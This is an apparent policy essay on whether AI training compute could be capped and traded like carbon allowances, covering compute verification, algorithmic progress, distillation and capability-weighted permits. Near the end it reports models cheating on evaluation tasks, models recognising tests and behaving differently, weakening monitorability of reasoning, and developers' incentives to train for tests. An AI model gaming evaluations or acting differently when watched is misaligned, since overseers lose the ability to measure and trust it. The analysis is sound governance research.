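### Re-running the work without giving away secrets

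Unlike the burning of gas, a calculation can be repeated if the developer keeps good records. The developer would save the model's state at regular intervals during training, along with the data and code used in between. The inspector would pick some of these intervals at random, re-run them and check that each one led to the next saved state. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector would have to allow small discrepancies.

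Checking a training run by re-running parts of it takes little compute. If a run has 10,000 intervals and 5 per cent of the records are false, re-running 60 intervals chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, using 0.6 per cent of the original compute. The check would also expose a developer that left out part of a run, because the saved states have to lead all the way from random starting numbers to the finished model. But it can't reveal a model that the developer never mentioned, or all the compute used to generate training data with another model. Finding those requires an account of all the chip-hours.

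Re-running training also gives the inspector access to the model's parameters and the training methods, which are the secrets developers guard most closely. Both are worth a great deal to a competitor if the model is a leading one, and the methods can be short enough to remember. A gas plant's fuel records contain nothing as sensitive. National regulators can limit the risk of leaks to some extent, since bank examiners and tax auditors already see confidential records and face penalties for leaking them. Inspections between rival governments lack this safeguard because the governments have no shared court to punish a leak.

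Most proposals for checks between rival governments involve a small data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. The work would be re-run there, and only the result of the check would be released. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The inspector would keep the hashes and could later ask the developer to show that a repeated calculation matched them. The design doesn't cover traffic between chips inside the data centre.

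In principle, a developer could avoid showing its work to anyone by using a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step of training and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. These systems still require a lot of computation, and fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model is the natural place to start. The certificate would also cover only the run the developer chose to prove.

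### How soon the methods could be ready

| | Basis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Literature and discussions with experts | Most methods need years of research, though physical access can often replace them |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Literature and 18 expert interviews | Six layers are possible, but states could probably get round the technical ones until research advances |
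| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Five families of agreement, under pessimistic assumptions | Rules on data-centre computing are unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) | 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale of readiness | The mechanisms that treaties need most are the least mature |
| AI Futures Project (2026) | Forecasts for a US–Chinese deal | Governments could locate 98.5% of chips |

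The third, *Verification for International AI Governance*, is an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and 25 colleagues. It assumes, among other things, that training across many sites would lose little efficiency and that governments would use AI in work involving military secrets. Its verdict is more encouraging than it may look, because it doesn't depend on developers staying in a few giant buildings. The plan requires special monitoring hardware in data centres, as well as a shared, trusted data centre.

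*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives a shorter timeline of one to two years for developing the verification technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop meters inside chips, then four more years before enough chips have them. If work had begun in April 2026, enough chips would have meters some time between late 2031 and 2034. The estimates differ partly because Plan A would fit equipment to existing data centres, while built-in meters become common only as new chips replace old ones. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding software faults, and operators can access them through the chip's firmware.

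At the end of 2026, a regulator could use cloud records, site visits, satellite images and rough power data. It could not yet buy a tamper-proof compute meter or send disputed work to a data centre that rival governments trust. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better equipment wouldn't remove the need for trust, because governments would still have to believe each other's initial declarations, rely on the inspectors and accept that nobody was using the visits to spy.

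### Compute records and fuel records

| | Gas-fired power station | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Outside record of the input | Supplier's invoice | Cloud bill, if the developer rents its chips |
| Conversion to the regulated unit | Fixed by chemistry | Depends on utilisation, typically 20–60% |
| Check against output | Metered electricity | No product with a fixed ratio to compute |
| Purpose of the activity | Makes no difference | Decides whether the developer needs a permit |
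| Independent verifier | Accredited company | No accreditation system yet |

The lack of verifiers would be the easiest gap to fill. Avellar and Grunewald want the US government to accredit private auditors for chip exports, and the same firms could check cloud bills and count chips. Utilisation is a smaller problem than it seems, because a regulator could apply one standard rate to every developer, much as the EU uses standard emission factors for small plants. Developers with higher utilisation would then pay less per FLOP, but all would know the rule.

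The most serious difference is that a compute regulator has to know what the work was for. A tonne of carbon dioxide needs an allowance whatever the plant's heat was used for, so a carbon inspector doesn't need to know. A regulator that charged for all chip-hours wouldn't need to know either, and it could probably check those hours for rented chips within a year or two. But it would also be charging hospitals and weather forecasters, which was the main objection to permits for hardware.

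### A trial that would settle the question

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the checks. A useful trial would last a few months at a working data centre with several thousand chips. One team would run an ordinary mix of work and add training runs whose size only the organisers knew, with a reward for each one that escaped notice. A second team would have to report the total training compute and every undeclared run, using the bills, power meters and sampled re-runs. The organisers would record the errors, false alarms, cost and any confidential information the second team learned.

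The result can be judged against the Commission's tolerance of 30 per cent. If the inspectors' error were that large, their figures might be accurate enough for a threshold but would leave about $20 million in doubt on a single run in the earlier permit market. An error of 5 per cent would reduce that to about $3 million, which would probably be acceptable in a market as long as few hidden runs went undetected.

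Testing for secret sites would need a separate exercise. The organisers could draw 2,000 serial numbers at random from the manufacturers' records and ask inspectors to find those chips and switch them on. If 98.5 per cent of all chips can be found, about 30 of the 2,000 should be missing, and the sample would estimate the true share to within about half a percentage point.

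## Whether a unit of compute stands for a fixed amount of risk

Carbon dioxide from a Polish power station spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, and the warming it causes is not concentrated near the plant, so it makes no difference to the climate whether that plant or a Spanish cement works holds the allowance. A tonne emitted in 2030 will also do about as much damage as one emitted today, so the EU can safely let firms save allowances for later.

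For a compute permit to work like an emissions allowance, 10^25 FLOP would have to carry about the same risk whichever developer used them, and about the same risk in 2030 as now. The second condition already fails, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year.

### The same ability for less compute

Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes to it. They express it through effective compute, which is the actual FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, 10^25 FLOP today can do as much as 3×10^25 FLOP could last year.

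In the most cited estimate, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the compute needed to pre-train a language model to a given standard fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates that use recent models show a faster decline.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then looked at Meta's Llama models, which come in families of different sizes trained by the same methods, to see how much the score rises with compute alone. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. At the frontier, scores rose by another 0.297 points a year that extra compute couldn't explain. The yearly fall in the compute needed is therefore:

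e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the 0.168 figure. One generation of Llama models on its own gives a fall by a factor of 4 a year, another gives a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, used a simpler method. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the models that successively reached it with the least compute and draws a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. A few unusual models can distort such lines badly, and the line for one level implies a 30,000-fold fall each year. MIRI's overall estimate is a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80 per cent chance that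 the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

This method measures how fast other developers catch up with an ability that one model already has. They can learn from that model's output and know the goal is achievable, so progress at the frontier may be slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and puts the rate at a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

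Experiments give lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions each cut the compute needed by less than half. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved more, and its advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach a modest standard and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating the results to the large models of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 2.1 times a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data, whose benefits both grow with scale, account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation covers a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute, so it could easily be wrong.

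In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the published training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per model. They found that compute efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that if the best inventions mainly help larger training runs, a cap that stops runs from growing will also slow algorithmic progress. Estimates of that progress made while frontier compute was growing fivefold a year would then be too high for an industry under a cap. However, Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

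### What a fixed cap would allow

Suppose a regulator caps training at 10^28 FLOP a year, enough for 20 runs the size of Grok 4's, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After three years the same cap would permit 27 times as much effective compute. To hold effective compute constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year. After three cuts the cap would be 3.7×10^26 FLOP, too little for one run the size of Grok 4's. The EU's carbon cap, by comparison, currently falls each year by about 6 per cent of its 2024 level.

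The other estimates lead to very different caps:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective compute after 3 years, fixed cap | Yearly cut to hold it constant | Cap after 3 years, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 3.9 times | 36% | 2.6×10^27 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 9 times | 52% | 1.1×10^27 |
| The 2024 study | 3 times | 27 times | 67% | 3.7×10^26 |
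| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 216 times | 83% | 4.6×10^25 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1,000 times | 90% | 1.0×10^25 |
| MIRI | 20 times | 8,000 times | 95% | 1.3×10^24 |

Suppose a regulator planned for the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. If it actually fell tenfold, effective compute would grow 37-fold in three years. If it fell only 1.57-fold, effective compute would shrink to a seventh over the same period. The EU can publish its reduction factor years ahead because a tonne doesn't change. An AI regulator would have to keep correcting its schedule, so nobody could say what a permit for 2030 was worth.

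Banking would also stop working. A developer that saved a permit for three years could use it to train a model with 27 times the effective compute the permit first allowed. The regulator would have to make saved permits expire or reduce the compute they cover by two thirds a year. Either rule would weaken the link between this year's price and later scarcity, which supports the price of an EU allowance.

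A falling cap is also harder to enforce. About 1,000 H100s running at a third of full speed can perform 10^25 FLOP in a year, and a group that small is much easier to hide than a large data centre. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments wanting to restrain AI will have to lower their compute limits as efficiency improves and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would probably be impossible. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, concludes that holding AI back for more than a few months would require some limits on research.

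### Abilities that a training permit misses

A developer can also improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this way of gaining capability as less dependent on training compute than earlier methods. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about one year's progress at the frontier. If permits covered only training compute, GPT-5 would have needed fewer of them than GPT-4.5 despite being more capable.

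Longer reasoning is expensive for a company serving millions of users, but someone who needs only a few good answers can easily afford it. If the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 8×10^15 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in less than half a minute.

The regulator could require permits for inference too, but that cap would weaken in the same way. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given test score with openly available models, then removes the effect of cheaper hardware. It estimates that the compute needed falls about threefold a year.

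Distillation weakens the link further, because it lets a small model copy much of a larger one's ability. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. If that ratio held for a model of Grok 4's size, the first developer would pay $500 million for permits at the ceiling price used earlier, and the imitator would pay $15 million. The imitator generally can't surpass the original this way. Distillation therefore does more to spread dangerous abilities than to create them, but a permit market meant to limit misuse has to address both.

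Some specialised models may be dangerous at a tiny fraction of frontier compute. In 2022, researchers at the small American drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had told a model to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The list was not a weapon, because making such a molecule is much harder than designing it, but no plausible compute cap would have covered the model.

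Two training runs of the same size can also differ in risk because of decisions that use almost no compute. Evo 2, a model of DNA released in 2025, took about 2×10^24 FLOP to train. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data to make the model less useful for designing them. A developer that included those viruses would need the same number of permits. Two chatbot companies that used equal amounts of compute would also need the same number, even if one guarded its model against theft and had it refuse dangerous requests while the other published its model for anyone to modify. Safeguards don't lower a FLOP count the way carbon capture lowers a power station's measured emissions.

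### When efficiency works against the cap

A high carbon price is supposed to make firms look for cleaner methods. In 2016 Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre estimated that the EU system had raised low-carbon patenting by regulated firms by as much as 10 per cent. If a steelworks halves its emissions per tonne and another steelworks uses the spare allowances, total emissions stay within the cap and the extra steel harms nobody.

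Compute permits also increase the reward for efficiency. Renting chips for a run of Grok 4's size costs about $830 million, so a method that halved the compute would save a developer $415 million. If permits for the run cost another $500 million, the same method would save $665 million, or 60 per cent more. The developer could then sell the spare permits or use them to train a second model. Total compute would stay within the cap, but the models trained with it would be more capable.

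Carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product of making steel, while compute is an input to the capability that worries the regulator. Training an equally capable model with less compute doesn't make it safer. A permit price could therefore speed up research into using less compute, which would make the cap ineffective.

How much permits affect research into more efficient methods depends on which compute needs a permit. The EU's way of counting leaves out most experiments, so if permits followed it, a developer could do this research without buying any. If permits covered experiments too, the research would become more expensive. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports on a University of Chicago review which found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. That supports covering all research compute, although developers would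 then also have to buy permits for a great deal of harmless work, including safety research.

### What compute still predicts

The most capable models still tend to be those with the most compute, which is an argument for using compute as the unit. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effect of compute from industry-wide progress, the skill of each company and the peculiarities of each model. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best models' compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while industry-wide progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

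Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among the major developers in about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Even within one company, and after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom. A cap might therefore restrain the strongest models while almost anyone could match last year's abilities with little compute.

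Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They drew a curve that 98 per cent of existing models fell below, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the prediction. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve. This is close to what a regulator would want to know, but each check covered only about three months. If efficiency triples each year, it improves by only 32 per cent in three months, which could easily go unnoticed.

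Both studies support using compute as a guide to frontier capability. But their main results use models released up to March 2025, when training models to reason was still fairly new, and count only pre-training compute. They would not capture exceptions like GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

Another defence is that a cap doesn't have to keep risk constant to be useful. Without a cap, frontier compute grows about fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year and 3,375-fold in three years. Under a fixed cap, only efficiency would grow, so effective compute would rise 27-fold in three years and take more than seven years to rise 3,375-fold. This is a strong argument for limiting compute to gain time, but it doesn't show that one developer's FLOP are as dangerous as another's, which trading requires.

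Regulators can also revise a cap, but the EU's experience suggests that ordinary legislation would be too slow. The current carbon reform is due to take more than eight months from proposal to final agreement. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability halves in under eight months. An AI regulator would need an automatic rule, perhaps one that cut the cap each quarter based on the latest efficiency measurements. The EU's market stability reserve is also automatic, but it responds to a number of allowances that the Commission can count, while the AI rule would rely on an estimate on which experts disagree by a factor of ten.

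### Giving some compute more weight

Regulators of other pollutants have had to deal with units that do unequal harm. They can use a trading ratio, which requires a more harmful source to surrender more allowances per unit. The EU already does this for different gases. A tonne of nitrous oxide traps about as much heat over a century as 265 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a chemical plant needs 265 allowances for each tonne of nitrous oxide it emits.

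Trading ratios can also allow for location. A ton of sulphur dioxide emitted upwind of a large city does far more damage to health than a ton emitted in an empty region, but the US market let power stations trade them one for one. In *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (2009), Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn estimated the damage per ton of emissions from about 10,000 American sources, and calculated that trading sulphur dioxide at ratios based on damage would bring a net gain of roughly $300 million to $900 million a year.

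In the two-firm example from the first section, each unit from firm B did three times the harm of a unit from firm A, and one-for-one trading produced a total harm of 310 at a cost of 1,350. Suppose instead that the regulator issues 310 allowances and firm B has to surrender three for each unit it emits. Each firm then cuts 22.5 units. The total harm is still 310, but the cost falls to 1,012.50 because a larger share of the cuts comes from firm B, where each cut prevents more harm.

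For AI, a regulator could demand more permits per FLOP for a biology model than for a chatbot, and fewer from a developer with good security. Christoph's discount for stronger safeguards is one such adjustment. The 2023 US executive order made a similar distinction by setting a reporting threshold 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The ratio behind that threshold would have to be much more accurate if it were used to set a price. At 1,000 to 1, Evo 2 would need permits for 2×10^27 FLOP, which would cost $2 billion at the earlier ceiling price, compared with about $3 million to rent the chips to train it. That might be reasonable for a model that could design a pandemic virus, but absurd for one that helps to find the causes of inherited disease. The executive order only had to identify models that officials should look at, so it didn't matter whether 1,000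 was the right ratio.

Muller and Mendelsohn could calculate their ratios from models of how pollution spreads and decades of data on its health effects. Nobody has comparable data for AI. Ratios for AI would also have to change as developers found new training methods and as society got better or worse at defending itself.

### How to test the link

Measuring algorithmic progress at several scales would be the cheapest useful experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists such measurements among the data researchers most need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also calls for better measurement, because published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Its pooled figure, mainly for inference, is about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

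A laboratory could train models with last year's methods and with this year's, each at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The six runs would cost about $4 million in rented chips, less than 1 per cent of the permit price for one run of Grok 4's size. If the newer methods' advantage grew steadily with scale, a cap on compute would also limit the gains from new methods, and so would lose its effect more slowly. If the advantage were the same at all three sizes, the regulator could use it as a first estimate of how fast to cut the cap. The laboratory would still need larger runs to check that the pattern holds at the frontier.

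A second test could repeat Zhang and colleagues' method with tasks relevant to risk, such as planning a cyberattack or solving problems in a virology laboratory. It would count all the compute used in training, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and check the predictions a year later. If large models trained with equal compute and released in the same year differed by less than a factor of two in effective compute, modest trading ratios might correct for the difference. If they differed by a factor of ten, a developer's choice of method would matter more than whether it held permits for one large run or five.

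Testers would also need to attack each model with its safeguards in place, because a user's chance of getting dangerous help depends on both those safeguards and the model's ability. If attackers succeeded 1 per cent of the time with one model and 50 per cent with another that used the same compute, a market that let their developers trade permits one for one would treat very different risks as equal.

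## Permits tied to measured capability

If equal amounts of compute can carry very different risks, a regulator could test each model and charge for what it can do. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better proxy for risk than training compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. A law could use test results in three ways:

- A capability permit would cover the ability itself. A developer might need one permit for each point its model scored on an official test.
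- A risk multiplier would keep compute as the unit but change the number of permits a run needs. The discount that Christoph proposes for stronger safeguards is a multiplier of this kind, based on independent evaluations.
- A capability limit would forbid models above a certain level, or allow them only with particular safeguards. Developers couldn't buy their way past it, so there would be nothing to trade.

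### What one evaluation is worth

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and permits cost $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the same rate as the earlier ceiling price.

| Risk multiplier | Permits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | $50 million |
| 1 | 100 | $100 million |
| 2 | 200 | $200 million |

The best and worst results of a single evaluation differ by $150 million, nearly as much as the roughly $166 million it would cost to rent the chips for the training run.

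A developer that lowers its multiplier from 1 to 0.5 saves $50 million. Christoph hopes developers will earn that saving by spending on security and safeguards. But if spending $5 million to train the model specifically for the test lowers the multiplier by the same amount, that is the better investment.

The multiplier also affects how much compute the cap allows. If the cap is 10^28 weighted FLOP a year and the average multiplier is 1, developers can use 10^28 FLOP. If the average falls to 0.8, they can use 1.25×10^28 FLOP, a quarter more, even though the cap has not changed. The scheme should allow this increase if models have become safer. But if developers have only become better at passing the tests, the limit on compute has loosened while official records still show full compliance.

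Timing is also a problem, because evaluators can't test a model until it exists. The regulator could require 200 permits at the start of training and return up to 150 after the tests. If three developers got the best result in the same month, 450 permits would come back onto the market and the price would probably drop. A bad result would also come too late to stop the training.

### Looking for a unit of capability

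A tradable unit of capability would need the same properties that let companies trade emissions by the tonne in the EU. Tonnes add up, they stay the same size from year to year, and a plant can estimate how many it will emit before it burns the fuel.

Percentage scores on a test can't be meaningfully added together. Two models that each answer 40 per cent of the questions aren't equivalent to one that answers 80 per cent, since both may fail on the same hard questions. The scale also stops at 100, so once most models score near the top, the regulator has to write a harder test, and a permit for one point then covers something different.

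The time horizon looks more promising because it has a natural unit. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% success rate.

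Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a simple version of the calculation. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α is the model's ability and β is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. At the horizon, p is one half and the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. With α = 3 and β = 0.5, log₂(t) is 6 and the horizon is 64 minutes. If the model succeeded on 62 per cent of 64-minute tasks, with β unchanged, α would be about 3.5 and the horizon about 128 minutes. If permits covered hours of time horizon, this modest improvement in the success rate would double the number the developer needed.

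Time horizons can't be meaningfully added together either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work. For the same reason, ten models with one-hour horizons can't replace one model with a ten-hour horizon, but a cap on total hours would treat them as equal.

Equal increases in the horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the relationship between task length and difficulty will be regular for tasks longer than those METR has used.

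Another candidate is an index that combines many tests, such as Ho and colleagues' capability score. It covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that it is not tied to an outside measure such as human time. Such scales have no natural zero or unit. If permits were proportional to Ho and colleagues' score, GPT-5, at 2.65 points, would need 27 per cent more permits than GPT-4.5, at 2.09. Adding 10 to every model's ability and every task's difficulty would not change the index's predictions, but GPT-5 would then need only 5 per cent more permits.

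| Unit | Adds up? | Stays the same? | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonne of carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes | Yes, from planned fuel use |
| Percentage score | No | Only until the test is too easy | No |
| Hour of time horizon | No | Changes with the tasks and the method | No |
| Point on a combined index | No | Depends on the tests and the chosen scale | No |

A regulator could forecast capability from the planned training compute, but it would then be charging for compute again under another name.

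Capability also differs from emissions because it can be reused. A plant emits each tonne once, while a developer can run many copies of a model at once for years. A capability permit would have to specify whether it covered the model, each copy or each year of use.

### How much the results vary

In METR's latest results, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. At this rate, a cap on total horizon hours that covers ten of today's best models would cover only one of next year's.

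METR needed the new tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At $10 million an hour, its developer's permits would have cost $120 million, with an interval of $53 million to $660 million. Soon afterwards METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks took people that long.

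Longer tasks are a temporary solution. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, METR will need tasks that take about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, by the end of 2027. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. At $100 an hour, timing four people on one 270-hour task would cost $108,000.

The human times are already a weak point. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid measurement for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that errors in these times would change the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time horizon is therefore a poor basis for calculating one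 developer's bill, although it is a good way to follow the industry's progress.

METR also revises its methods. In March 2026, it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. In a permit market based on those measurements, the correction would have changed what developers owed for models they had already trained.

Results depend heavily on elicitation, the work evaluators do to get the best performance out of a model. This includes providing a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compared three scaffolds on five models, warns that published scores combine the model's capability with the effect of the scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier METR work on certain tasks in which better elicitation made much more difference than switching to another version of the model.

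A test that allows only one attempt can also understate what a model can do with several. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of finding a way into a computer system on each attempt, it scores 20 per cent on such a test. A criminal who can try ten times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, succeeds 89 per cent of the time. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) examined 21 models on 16 benchmarks and found that choosing among models and sampling several answers produced substantially higher scores than the standard method, which usually takes one answer from one model.

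High scores attract customers, so developers today have a reason to show evaluators how to get the most from a model. A risk multiplier would reverse this incentive, because every useful hint to the evaluators could cost the developer millions of dollars. Koessler and colleagues list a similar argument against risk thresholds, which is that thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates of risk.

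Models that cheat on tests also make capability hard to measure. METR couldn't give a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model had cheated on the tasks. A regulator could set a high default multiplier for such cases, much as the EU fills gaps in chimney data with a deliberately high figure. At a default of 2, the developer in the earlier example would pay $100 million more than at a multiplier of 1, so developers and the regulator would argue at length about what counted as cheating.

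Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The multiplier would then be too low for their behaviour in ordinary use. Evaluators sometimes check for this by reading a model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

A program can check the answers to software tasks, but many abilities that could matter for safety, such as choosing a good research direction, depend on judgement. METR has asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These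 ratings are informative, but it would be hard to justify a $50 million difference in permit costs with a rating as imprecise as "borderline".

### What happened when banks estimated their own risk

Christoph points to banking as a precedent for weighting by risk. A bank must fund part of each loan with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers don't repay. Under the international rules known as Basel II, the basic requirement was:

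capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

A €10 million loan with a risk weight of 100 per cent requires €800,000 of capital. At 50 per cent it requires €400,000, which leaves the bank with more money for other loans. Earlier rules had given nearly all company loans the same weight, so they gave banks no reward for choosing safer borrowers. Basel II let banks calculate the weights with their own statistical models once the supervisor had approved those models.

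*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) examines how this worked in Germany, which introduced the rules in 2007. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so the paper compares loans that had moved to the new method with loans still waiting. The banks' models gave the loans under the new method lower probabilities of default and lower risk weights, but more of those borrowers defaulted and the banks lost more money on them. The models underestimated the default rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

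In a summary for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Behn and colleagues explain that banks charged more for the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests that the banks knew the ratings were too favorable. The pattern also held among loans to the same company in the same year, so differences between borrowers can't easily explain it. It persisted every year until the data ended in 2012.

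Banks that adopted the new method needed less capital and increased their lending by about 9 per cent compared with banks that kept the old one. Only large banks could afford the compliance costs, so the rules favoured the banks whose failure would do the most damage. An AI scheme could similarly favour the largest developers if only they could afford the evaluations that earn a low multiplier.

The regulated firms made these estimates themselves, whereas Christoph wants independent evaluators. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest if the regulator chose and paid the evaluators. In the EU system, the plants pay their own verifiers. But German supervisors had examined every bank's model before approving it, and the estimates were still too low. Economists could discover this because thousands of borrowers had defaulted or repaid. No such record exists for AI-assisted pandemics,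 so nobody could calculate how far the multipliers were wrong.

Independent evaluators also depend on the developer for information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how little of it the public may see. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That precaution may be sensible, but in a permit market it would mean competitors had to accept each other's multipliers without seeing the reasons for them. By contrast, anyone can look up a European power station's verified emissions.

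### When rough weights are good enough

Christoph's argument that imperfect pricing is better than none gets real support from the two-firm example, where firm B's units do three times the harm and the correct ratio is 3. Suppose the regulator gets that ratio wrong but still issues the number of allowances that holds total harm to 310:

| Allowances firm B surrenders per unit | Cost of the cuts |
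|---|---|
| One-third | 2,362.50 |
| 1 (no weighting) | 1,350 |
| 2 | 1,050 |
| 3 (correct) | 1,012.50 |
| 9 | 1,134 |

A ratio of 2 achieves almost 90 per cent of the possible saving, and even a ratio of 9 is better than no weighting. A ratio is worse than no weighting only if it treats firm B's units as the less harmful ones. So a regulator that knows which models are more dangerous, but not by how much, could improve on a flat charge.

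The calculation assumes that firm B can't influence its own ratio. Suppose the regulator expects a ratio of 3 and issues 310 allowances, and then firm B persuades the evaluators to lower its ratio to 2. Without any cuts, firm A needs 100 allowances and firm B needs 200. Their total of 300 is less than the 310 available, so the price falls to zero and neither firm cuts anything. Total harm rises to 400, whereas the same ratio of 2 did little damage when the regulator had planned for it.

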